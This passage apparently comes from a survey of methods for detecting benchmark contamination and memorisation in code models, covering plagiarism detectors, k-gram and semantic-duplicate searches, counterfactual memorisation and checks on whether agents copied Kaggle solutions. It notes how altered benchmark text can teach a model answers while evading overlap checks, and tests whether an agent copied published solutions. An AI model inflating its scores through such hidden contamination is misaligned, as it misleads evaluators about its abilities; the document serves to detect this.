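If none of these explains the similarity, Zeidman concludes that someone copied. That conclusion is only as reliable as the list and the searches. The list has no separate entry for code that the task requires, which is probably the most common innocent cause in benchmark answers. Some evidence also fits more than one explanation. Shared misspellings helped to prove copying in the Avant! case, but Zeidman lists them as a sign of a common author, and a programmer who changes jobs may keep making the same mistakes.

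Zeidman (2023) links this filtering directly to the three-step legal test in a workshop description. CodeMatch can remove the elements an expert lists, but the expert still has to decide which elements are unprotected. The software also works mainly with the text of the code, while the legal test also covers structure. *Comparing C Code Trees* (2004), which quotes the legal test, says that literal copying is easy to spot but that recognising copied methods and structures often requires human judgement.

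### Accuracy on short programs and rewritten code

Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen tested JPlag on four sets of student programs after checking every pair by hand. They counted a pair as flagged if its similarity was above 50%.

| Exercise | Average lines | Pairs | Copied pairs | Copied pairs caught | Other pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow through a network | 236 | 378 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
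| Multiplying permutations | 43 | 1,770 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Clustering numbers | 118 | 496 | 0 | – | 0 |
| A simple game | 263 | 1,711 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

JPlag made no mistakes on the three longer exercises. On the short one, it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the innocent pairs, but these made up seven of the 11 pairs it flagged. The researchers were also unsure about the six "copied" pairs. They thought the students had at most partly worked together, and said one could just as well call the programs independent.

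Results on even shorter programs can be much worse. Dickey (2025), in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, cites a study in which MOSS flagged 93% of submissions for some problems with solutions of about ten lines, although there was no evidence of cheating. Many HumanEval solutions are about this short. Schleimer and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever reported a false positive from MOSS, but they meant hash collisions, in which two different passages happen to get the same number. MOSS can correctly match two programs even when neither student copied.

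Rewriting can make detectors miss copies. In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) report that automated rewriting can make a copy look less like its source than unrelated student programs look like each other. They tested two defences for JPlag in more than four million comparisons. The defences widened the median gap in similarity between copies and unrelated programs by up to 99.65 percentage points for one kind of automated rewriting, but by at most 19 points for rewriting by AI.

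Sağlam and Schmid measured the gap between medians because they think no fixed threshold suits every set of programs. Prechelt and colleagues' results support this view, although the team found that a 50% threshold worked about as well as any other rule. For the network exercise, any threshold from 47% to 85% separated the copies perfectly. When volunteers disguised copies of the game, the best range was 22% to 43%, and even that missed one program. But someone eventually has to choose a threshold, and the gap between medians doesn't give its false positive rate.

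Detectors also miss ideas that people share without sharing code. Dickey, who has taught competitive programming for seven semesters, found that students who solved a problem together but wrote their programs separately almost never triggered a detector, unless the programs were short. Detectors would similarly miss a model's use of a leaked solution if it took only the idea.

### The decision that a person has to make

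Stanford University's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the web page for MOSS, warns that the software cannot determine why two programs are similar and that its scores do not prove plagiarism. Someone has to read the code, and the case for plagiarism should be as convincing as if a person had noticed the similarity without MOSS. The makers of Dolos and CodeMatch also leave the decision to a person.

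Reviewers cannot always tell from reading the code whether a similarity is a coincidence. *Plagiarism deterrence for introductory programming* (Cohen, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that compares each student's closest match with the student's average similarity to the rest of the class, and calculates a p-value from the results. In the early weeks of a course with 425 students, teaching staff often could not say whether two nearly identical programs were alike by coincidence, even when the p-value was below 0.00001.

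The p-value only measures how unusual the match is under a curve fitted to the class, though the researchers interpret it as the probability that a student worked independently. Staff became more confident as the exercises grew more complex. In the midterm exam, they gave no credit to seven of the 369 students who submitted work. None of the seven disputed the decision, and two confessed.

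## How closely a training document must match a test item

An evaluator searching for leaked test items has to compare each one with millions or billions of training documents. Unlike a lecturer with two suspicious programs, the evaluator can't read them all, and so needs a rule for how close a match must be. Judges face a similar choice when they decide how generally to describe a program.

### Five levels of match

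Suppose again that a benchmark item reads "Write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list", and that the gold solution is `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. A training document could match it at any of these levels:

| Level | What the training document contains |
|---|---|
| Same text | The question and the gold solution, word for word |
| New names | `return sorted(set(scores))[-2]` |
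| Paraphrase | "Find the runner-up's score, counting ties once", solved with a loop |
| Translation | The question in Arabic, or the solution in JavaScript: `[...new Set(xs)].sort((a, b) => a - b).at(-2)` |
| Same underlying problem | A function for the k-th largest distinct number: `return sorted(set(xs))[-k]` |

The document in the last row doesn't mention the second-largest number, but anyone who can solve the problem it contains can solve the test item by setting k to 2.

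Variants of test items can get into training data without anyone meaning to cheat. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) lists synthetic data as one route. A model that has learned a test item may write variants of it, and developers may then train another model on that output. The paper also lists overfitting during model selection, where developers keep choosing the model version that scores best on a benchmark. Searching the training data cannot detect this, because the benchmark influences the choice of model without being in the data.

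### Word-overlap checks

Most developers look for word k-grams that a training document shares with a test item. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for 13-grams that occurred in both the training data and a benchmark. It deleted each match from the training data, along with a 200-character window around it (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

But they ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, because most such phrases were common expressions or legal boilerplate. This works like the limit on appearances in MOSS and has the same weakness. A test question that had spread to 11 web pages could be mistaken for a common phrase.

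A 13-gram check cannot find the example question on its own, because the question has only 12 words. An 8-gram check has five 8-grams to look for, but all five include the word "distinct", so changing that word to "unique" would hide the whole question. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports that a reasonable k-gram length depends on how long the benchmark's texts are.

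The check also needs a rule for how much overlap counts as a match. *Infini-gram* (2024) discarded a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the test data. This removed 0.08% of the 931 million documents in RedPajama, an open training collection. However, this rule would keep a long web page that quotes one test question. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an open model, measured containment in the other direction. It flagged a test item if more than half of the item's tokens were in 8-grams shared with a single training example. This avoids the problem with long pages, and also caught mathematics problems that differed from a test item only in their numbers.

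Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four overlap measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Since nobody could say for certain which items should count as contaminated, they judged each measure by the gain it appeared to reveal:

estimated gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items the measure calls clean

The best measure overall counted only the longest matching passage in each item. It found significant gains on ten benchmarks, and was the only one of the four to find any on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (a set of basic Python exercises). The other three add up all the matching passages, so stock phrases can inflate the overlap. If a 60-token question shares phrases of 8, 9 and 11 tokens with three unrelated web pages, adding them up gives an overlap of 28/60, or 47%, while the longest match gives 11/60, or 18%. One phrase that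 caused this problem in practice was "to make every square inch of the".

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues also found that a measure misses leaks if it uses k-grams longer than eight tokens or ignores matches that occur only once in the training data. The best threshold varied with both the model and the benchmark. But their way of comparing measures is flawed, since a model may do better on the flagged items because they are easier. The measure that flags the most easy items would then look best. They partly acknowledge this problem by calling this kind of evidence correlational.

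Developers have mostly checked for contamination with long k-grams. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reviewed the checks that developers disclosed for nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method that the developers named relied on matching text, and the k-grams ranged in length from 10 to 20. Google mentioned a check on meaning for Gemini 2.5 but did not explain it. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) used a 13-gram check on synthetic textbooks and warned that it could not rule out paraphrased leaks.

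### A plagiarism detector on training data

Code-plagiarism detectors can find copied code with renamed identifiers, which word-overlap checks often miss. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) used the detector Dolos to search code from two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the gold solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems and 500 of MBPP's.

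Comparing a short solution with a whole training file would tell them little, and running Dolos on every passage would have been far too expensive. They estimated that searching the Stack's Python files for MBPP alone would take about 520,000 processor-hours. They therefore searched in two stages:

1. They moved a window the length of the gold solution through each file, one character at a time. At each position they calculated the edit similarity, which falls with the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.
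2. They kept the 500 most similar passages for each problem and compared those with the gold solution in Dolos.

The final score for a passage p and a gold solution g was the higher of the two results, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

S(p, g) = max(edit similarity, Dolos similarity)

Taking the maximum lets each measure catch copies that the other misses. Dolos gave 0 to a near-exact copy that someone had commented out, while edit similarity drops when the names change. But Dolos only scores solutions that pass the first stage, and one with new names and a different layout might not make the top 500. The search therefore mainly covers the first two levels in the table.

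Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as "seen" if its best match scored 100:

| Training collection | MBPP solutions seen | HumanEval solutions seen |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| The Stack | 20.8% | 18.9% |

The Stack's figures are high even though its makers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching text. However, a perfect score doesn't always mean the programs are the same. Dolos gave 100 to a pair of programs with opposite conditions.

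Even when a training document does match a test item, it may not leak the answer. One MBPP question asks for "the closest smaller number than n", and its gold solution is `return (N - 1)`. Similar code occurred at least ten times in the Stack, as it would in any large collection of programs, yet StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, got the question wrong. The matching code was probably not presented as an answer to that question.

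### Removing matches can remove easy questions

The researchers then recalculated each model's score without the seen questions:

| Model | Training collection | HumanEval, before and after | MBPP, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | The Stack | 30.5% → 22.6% | 41.6% → 33.8% |
| Pythia-12B | The Pile | 9.8% → 4.2% | 17.8% → 17.0% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | The Pile | 14.6% → 8.3% | 19.6% → 18.4% |

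These falls would be expected even if the models had memorized nothing. Easy questions tend to have short, standard solutions, which are the most likely to appear in a large collection of code. Suppose a benchmark has 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its score is 34%. If a search finds matches only for the easy questions, removing them lowers the score to 20%, even though the matches did not help the model.

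To check for this, Riddell and colleagues tested models on the seen questions after training on the other collection. The Stack contained matches for 104 MBPP questions, only two of which also had matches in the Pile. CodeGen-NL, which trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of all 500. The 104 were therefore harder than average for a model that had seen almost none of the solutions. StarCoderBase, which trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of them and 33.8% of the rest. This is good evidence that its training helped with those questions.

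HumanEval has no equally good control. The Stack contained matches for 31 of its questions, but the Pile also contained matches for 16 of those, so CodeGen-NL had probably been trained on about half of the solutions. StarCoderBase's fall from 30.5% to 22.6% may therefore be partly due to the removal of easier questions. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between training on solutions and higher scores does not depend on difficulty, but their evidence supports this only for MBPP.

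### Translated test items

A translation usually shares no k-grams with the original question, but a model can still learn from it. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small models on English material plus Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All four scored higher on the original English questions the more Arabic questions they had trained on, with total gains of 2.8 to 11.3 percentage points. Two detectors that worked only in English mostly missed the exposure.

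Some of the gain may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. The experiment did not include a comparison model trained on the same number of other Arabic questions, which would have isolated that effect.

### Semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for matches at every level, including the loosest. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. They studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. The search had three steps:

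1. An embedding model converted the test items and about 260 gigabytes of training text into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers included all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the data from the earlier stages.
2. For each test item, they took 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it accepted.

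They found duplicates for every MBPP problem they tested and for 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site. They then ran several AI developers' published filters and some standard methods, including a code-clone detector, on the duplicate pairs. All of the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

Another model sorted 2,350 of the pairs by how the training example resembled the test item:

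| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language or human language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| The complementary problem, solved with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest group in both columns is at the loosest level. Training on a duplicate can also teach a model the wrong answer. For an MBPP question about the volume of a sphere, the search found a C function that returns `(4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3)`. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function's answer is too small. The pair still counted as a duplicate because the judge compared only the tasks, not their solutions.

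Spiesberger and colleagues describe their percentages as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false positives would raise the percentages. On pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, the first judge marked up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates in some categories. If it wrongly marked 5% of unrelated texts, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance of at least one false duplicate, assuming the errors were independent.

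Such errors hardly affect the MBPP result, because about 40% of the MBPP candidates were duplicates, far more than the errors could explain. For CodeForces, the researchers confirmed only 1,150 pairs, less than 3% of the candidates, so the 75.9% figure depends heavily on how many errors the second model caught.

### Training on semantic duplicates

To see whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on variants of one half. They used MBPP, murder mysteries from the reasoning benchmark MuSR, and logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. For comparison, they also trained on exact copies. The ranges in the table cover several ways of making the variants.

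| Benchmark | Score before | After exact copies: trained half, other half | After semantic duplicates: trained half, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9%, 87.3% | 85.7–87.5%, 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4%, 43.4% | 28.0–39.2%, 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0%, 48.8% | 55.1%, 53.6% |

After training on semantic duplicates of half of the MuSR mysteries, Olmo 3 improved just as much on the other half. It had apparently learned how this kind of mystery works, since remembering individual answers would have helped only with the half it had trained on. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles raised scores little or not at all, and one set of variants lowered them. Olmo 3 had also trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic before the experiment, so the half left out of the experiment's training was not really unseen.

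The researchers call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The gain on MuSR seems shallow because scores on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, did not rise. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout, so the test might have missed a real improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, by contrast, raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary progress in basic Python.

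Training on texts that were similar to the test items but not duplicates did not improve scores, so general exposure to the same topic is not enough to produce these gains.

A second experiment used a smaller dose. The researchers estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR variants, four for each of 125 mysteries, which is the same rate per mystery. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without the variants.

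Spiesberger and colleagues call this a natural level of contamination, but they took the rate from MBPP and found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, MuSR-style stories made up 5% of the training set. Part of Olmo 3's apparent gain came from the uncontaminated version getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

### Searching web-scale text

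Few evaluators have the resources to embed a whole training collection, but searching one for exact text now requires far fewer. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three recent releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The index is 44% the size of the text, while an earlier search tool's index was six times the size of the text. Anyone can use the project's website to count how often a phrase occurs, usually within seconds.

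To check a test question, they divide it into overlapping passages of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and look up every passage:

η = passages that occur at least once in the collection / all passages

They call the question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. Changing "distinct" to "unique" would make the example question clean here too, because all five of its passages include at least the first letter of "distinct".

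The researchers also publish results for newer web crawls. The table uses Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* and gives the lowest and highest share of dirty questions in six crawls from 2025:

| Benchmark | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 74.2% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 3.3% | 40.0% |
| MMLU | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| MBPP | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| HumanEval | 0.0% | 0.6% |
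| SWE-bench | 0.0% | 0.2% |

GSM8K's contamination rate was 0.7% in one crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after. Two developers who both train on "the web" could therefore have very different contamination levels, depending on which crawls they use. Developers also filter crawls before training, so a contaminated question in a crawl did not necessarily reach a model.

The low figures for code may miss some contamination. The system normally searches for questions, so it could mark a SWE-bench item clean even if the gold patch was in the same crawl. High figures can also mislead. In another web collection, 40.1% of the items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, were marked dirty. For tests of this kind, the system searches for the passage, and SQuAD took its passages from Wikipedia. A match may only mean that the collection includes the Wikipedia article, without SQuAD's questions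 or answers.

### Leaks and ordinary practice

A looser rule catches more leaks, but it also catches material that any programmer might study. One MBPP question asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. One of its semantic duplicates is an exercise that asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Kadane's algorithm, which is standard textbook material, solves both. The writer of the exercise could have written it without having heard of MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), that semantic duplicates can come from independent reinvention.

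If a student had practised on the exercise and saw that the same method would work on the binary string, they would deserve the mark. It would be odd to call the answer memorised, whether it came from a student or a model. But the score would be weaker evidence that either could solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

The right level therefore depends on what the score is supposed to show. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model remembers particular answers, the search should cover copies, renamed code, paraphrases and translations, but not problems that only share an algorithm. If a developer presents the score as evidence that a model can handle new kinds of problem, the search should include those problems too. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, which would help show whether a gain extends beyond the first.

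A contamination rate also means little unless the evaluator says what counted as a match. For MBPP, the rate is under 2% for near-verbatim questions in the 2025 crawls, 20.8% for gold solutions in the Stack, and 100% for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Much of this difference comes from how a match is defined, and some from the collections searched.

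## Comparison with independently written answers

A close match between a model's answer and the gold solution is evidence of copying only if independent work would seldom produce it. Judges decide this by relying on experts and their own sense of what is standard. An evaluator can instead measure it by collecting answers from people or models that had no chance to copy and checking how alike they are. LiCoEval took its independent baseline from functions that the model had not seen.

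### Counterfactual memorisation

The most direct baseline is the same model trained without the item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a formula, which later work such as *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) if x is in S] − E[M(A(S), x) if x is not in S]

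Here x is a text and S is a random part of the training data. A(S) is the model trained on S, M measures how well that model does on x, and E is the average over many choices of S and many training runs.

Suppose an evaluator trains 400 models, each on a random quarter of the data, so that about 100 of them train on a given benchmark item. If 80 of those 100 solve the item and 90 of the other 300 do, the independent baseline is 0.30 and the item's counterfactual memorisation is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The evaluator can use the same 400 models for every item, because a different 100 or so will have trained on each one.

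Zhang and colleagues did this for three collections of text, using small models and counting how often each model predicted the next token correctly. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65. An article about stock options, one of many built from the same template, scored only 0.04, because models not trained on it had been trained on others like it. The hardest texts also scored low, because even models trained on them predicted them badly.

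Training 400 frontier models to check a benchmark is impractical, but *TRAP* (2026) shows that comparing a target model that trained on the item with a reference model that did not is enough to get the right answer on average. Both must go through the same training, with the data split at random. The result from a single pair is noisy, though. In the example above, one pair would have a 56% chance of showing that exposure helped, a 38% chance of showing no difference and a 6% chance of showing that exposure hurt. One pair is therefore better for estimating how much of a whole benchmark a model has memorised than for judging a single answer.

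### Removing every copy

Leaving out one document may not make a model independent of an item. If a gold solution is on 50 web pages, removing one of them will hardly change what the model writes. The solution's counterfactual memorisation would be close to zero, even if the model could reproduce it word for word. Zhang and colleagues found lower counterfactual memorisation for texts with more duplicates. An evaluator therefore needs a reference model that was trained on none of the copies.

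In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and gave each one the first 25 tokens of every training document. When a model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly, they deleted that 50-token passage from the training data wherever it occurred. They then trained a new model on the remaining data, and it still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

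Many of these passages had near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Others required no memory, because a model given "Part I | Part II | Part III" can continue by counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found that licence notices and other boilerplate were especially common among the passages the model could complete. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter, which also deleted text that shared shorter runs of tokens with a passage, the share the new model could complete fell to about 1%.

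An evaluator who used the first new model as a reference would have concluded that exposure played no part in 40% of the passages, compared with 1% under the stricter filter. How clean a reference model is depends on the search that removed the item from its data, so the choice of how closely a document must match matters here too.

*What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) still treats completion as strong evidence that a text was in the training data in some form, because near-duplicates and simple patterns explained the exceptions. That inference is reasonable if the developer is honest. However, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on altered versions of a passage, changing capitals or replacing some words with random tokens so that no long run of tokens matched the original. After a few training steps, the models could write the original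 passage. A dishonest developer could teach a model a benchmark this way and still pass a k-gram check.

### Functional memorisation

Evaluators who cannot train a reference model can sometimes use an existing one. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues used open models whose developers had also released earlier versions. For OLMo-3, the target model had gone through an extra training stage that included the code they were studying, and the reference model was a copy saved before that stage.

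The researchers wanted functions that a model could not easily guess. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines and asked a small language model whether each one revealed logic that its owner would want to keep confidential, such as a pricing formula. Textbook algorithms, tutorial code and solutions to programming contests did not count, and only 7% to 10% of the functions passed. This is similar to a court's filtration step, except that a language model decides what to exclude. But much of HumanEval would fail the same filter, so the results may not apply to benchmarks like it.

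The researchers then gave the target and reference models each function's name, its arguments and the code just before the function, and had them write the body. They left out the docstring, which would have described what the function should do. They counted an answer as near-verbatim if its BLEU score, which measures shared runs of up to four tokens, was at least 0.75 out of 1.

The larger OLMo-3 target model reproduced 1.6% of the 5,000 functions from CraneCode, a collection of rewritten Python code, nearly word for word. The reference model reproduced 1.2%, although it had not yet trained on CraneCode. The target reproduced functions that the reference did not in only 0.5% of cases. Testing the target model alone would have turned up about 80 close matches, but the extra training made no visible difference for roughly two-thirds of them.

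A model can also reproduce what a function does in code that looks quite different. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorisation, and they counted a function only if it met three conditions:

- sim_func(x, x_T) ≥ 0.8
- sim_text(x, x_T) < 0.75
- sim_func(x, x_R) < 0.8

Here x is the original function, x_T is the target model's version and x_R is the reference model's. The text similarity is the BLEU score, and the functional similarity is

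sim_func = inputs on which both programs behave identically / all valid inputs

To measure it, a coding agent built a working environment for each function, with stand-ins for any databases or websites the function used. The agent designed ten inputs, ran all three programs on each, and recorded everything an outside observer could notice, including return values, errors and files written. The researchers accepted a result only if at least eight inputs worked, covered at least 80% of the original's lines and produced at least two different outcomes. The agent met these conditions for about 90% of functions, though only 80% in Rust, and typically took two to five minutes per function.

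Depending on the model and the language, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. In one example, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model's version had a BLEU score of just 0.26 but behaved identically to the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version did so on none of them.

For the larger OLMo-3 model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution tests flagged. Of the close text matches it did find, 66.9% behaved differently from the original, so the execution tests did not flag them. Some of these shared only boilerplate or comments with the original.

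The reference models did not exactly match the target models, which could bias the measured rate in either direction. Some of the code had also been in the earlier training data, so a reference model could have memorised it, which would make the rate too low. The target models had also trained on a lot of other material and may have become better at programming in general, which would make the rate too high.

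The larger OLMo-3 model reproduced some functions in behaviour but not in text. These functions had an average of 83 semantic near-duplicates in the Python data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce at all. The model may have learned the logic from the whole group of similar functions rather than from the one under test.

An evaluator would need to change this method before using it on benchmark answers, because all passing answers behave much like the gold solution. Matching behaviour was informative in this experiment because the models had no description to work from.

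Running the programs is slow, so Meeus and colleagues also asked language models to judge whether two functions did the same thing. The best judge caught 68% of the true matches at a 1% false positive rate. But only about 2% of the functions were true matches, so around two in five of the functions it flagged would have been false matches.

In *DIFUZZI*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) gave three language models pairs of programs that behaved differently. The models detected the difference at least 95% of the time when the programs differed by one small edit, but only 51% to 82% of the time when someone had written the second program separately. This weakness matters for an independent baseline because a language model used as a judge could make independent programs seem more alike than they are. Dristi and Dwyer's own tool, which runs both programs on up to 1,000 generated inputs, detected 92% of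 these differences.

### Comparing agents with human solutions

Evaluators of commercial models seldom have a reference model, but they can compare a model's answers with human-written ones. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models and often publish their code as notebooks. The paper used Dolos to compare the agents' submissions with each competition's top notebooks. It planned a manual review of any pair with a similarity above 60%, and reported no plagiarism. However, it did not base the 60% threshold on any measurement of similarity between independently written answers.

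*SWE Atlas* has the same problem. On tasks that asked agents to reorganise code without changing what it did, the lines that Claude Opus 4.6 added had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.51 with the lines in the gold patch, and the average for GPT-5.4 was 0.35. On tasks that asked for new tests, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.11.

*SWE Atlas* treats all these figures as signs of independent work, but nobody can tell whether 0.51 is high without knowing how similar two engineers' patches would be if they worked independently. Almost two-thirds of the reorganisation tasks specified the interface that the new code had to have, which would make some lines match even without copying. The average could also hide copying, because it would still be 0.51 if a fifth of the patches were identical to the gold patch and the others had a similarity of 0.39.

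Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) did measure a baseline in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, which tests whether their agent, Malena, copied published solutions to 30 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. They used Dolos to compare 1,350 human solutions with every saved snapshot of Malena's code, which made 924,750 pairs. They scored each pair by containment because Malena's files were usually much shorter than the human solutions. For the baseline, they scored 473,850 pairs of human solutions in the same way.

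| Containment | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human solutions | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
| Malena and a human solution | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

The check flagged a pair if both its containment and its longest matching run were above the 95th percentile for human pairs. None of the 924,750 pairs met both conditions. The containment threshold was 0.143, so the check should have caught a Malena file that took even 15% of its code from one of these notebooks, if the longest matching run also exceeded its threshold.

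The percentiles in the table are much weaker evidence than the absence of flags. The number of pairs implies 685 snapshots of Malena's code. If Malena had copied every one from some notebook, the copied pairs would be less than 0.1% of the total, too few to affect even the 99th percentile.

### Whether the human solutions were independent

Brilliantov and colleagues describe the human solutions as independently written but report no test of this. Kaggle competitors can read one another's public notebooks, and some may have borrowed from them. In the table, 1% of the human pairs had a containment above 0.453, more than 50 times the median. This gives some reason to suspect borrowing, though shared templates or standard code could also explain such pairs.

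Copying among the human answers would raise the threshold. Suppose that 94 of 100 human pairs have a containment below 0.05, and the other six involve copying and have a containment of 0.60. The threshold, set at the 95th percentile, is then 0.60, and an agent could take half its program from a notebook without exceeding it. Without those six pairs, the threshold would be below 0.05.

Pooling the competitions has the opposite effect and lowers the threshold. Only about 7% of the pairs in each group came from the same competition. The rest compared programs for unrelated tasks, which are less likely to be alike. If the same-competition pairs were the most similar, about 70% of the human pairs from the same competition would exceed the threshold, which is the 95th percentile of the pool, so ordinary solutions to the same problem would often cross it. The researchers did not calculate a threshold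 from same-competition pairs alone, so we can't tell whether borrowing or pooling had the larger effect.

Malena's code was also much less similar to the human solutions than those solutions were to one another, which is a little suspicious. Malena wrote short files, while people wrote long notebooks, and people may share habits that an agent does not. If so, the similarity between human solutions is a poor guide to how similar Malena's code would be to a notebook if Malena had copied nothing. A better baseline would be the similarity between Malena's code and human solutions on competitions held after its underlying model was trained.

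None of this makes it likely that Malena copied large amounts of code from the notebooks in the collection. It could still have copied from solutions outside the collection or remembered a winning idea and written its own code for it.

### Background subtraction

In their other check, the researchers avoided the pooling problem by comparing only solutions to the same competition. They split each file into chunks and used an embedding model to compare the chunks. For each chunk, they took the similarity score of the closest match in the other file, then averaged these scores in both directions.

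Two unrelated machine-learning programs will also get a fairly high score, because both load data, train a model and save the results. To measure this, the researchers took 5,000 random pairs of Malena's code and human code from different competitions. The median score was 0.504, which they subtracted from every other score:

| Solutions to the same competition | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
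|---|---|---|---|
| Two human solutions, before subtraction | 0.634 | 0.778 | 0.882 |
| Malena and a human solution, before subtraction | 0.638 | 0.726 | 0.746 |
| Two human solutions, after subtraction | 0.130 | 0.273 | 0.377 |
| Malena and a human solution, after subtraction | 0.134 | 0.222 | 0.242 |

Almost four-fifths of Malena's median score of 0.638 was background similarity that any two programs of this kind would share. Someone who saw only the score might think Malena's code was suspiciously close to the human solutions.

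Subtracting the same number from both groups cannot change which group scores higher, though. The evidence against copying is that, at the median, Malena's code was about as similar to a human solution as two human solutions were to each other, and in the upper percentiles, which cover the most similar pairs, it was less similar. The upper-percentile comparison has the same two weaknesses as before. Borrowing between competitors would raise the human scores, and a small number of copied files would not show up.

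Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that an agent with memorised solutions would do nearly as well in a single reply as in a long session where it can run its code. Agents did much better when they could run code, which is evidence against their reproducing memorised programs. However, a model that had memorised only the winning method would still have to write and debug the code.

### Which baseline to use

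Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, considered testing for memorisation by measuring how closely language models' code matched the human originals, but decided against it. Their classifiers for telling model-written Python from human-written Python had done much worse on code from newer projects, possibly because the language models had memorised the older ones. But many of the functions, such as one that returns a stored value, had only a few natural forms, so a close match would be weak evidence of memorisation.

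Similarity alone can't settle whether a model memorised an answer. Comparison with a reference model largely solves this problem. If a reference model that hasn't seen the original writes the same short function, the match is no longer evidence of memorisation. The target model might still have recalled the function, but it could presumably have written it anyway, so the score is not misleading.

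Different comparisons deal with different innocent explanations:

| Innocent explanation | Comparison that tests it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programs of this kind all contain such code | Answers to unrelated tasks | Does not account for code that the particular task requires |
| The task leads most people to write this | Answers that different people wrote to the same task | People may have copied one another, and may write differently from a model |
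| A model this capable would have written it anyway | A reference model with the same abilities | Few evaluators have one, and it must not have seen copies or close variants |

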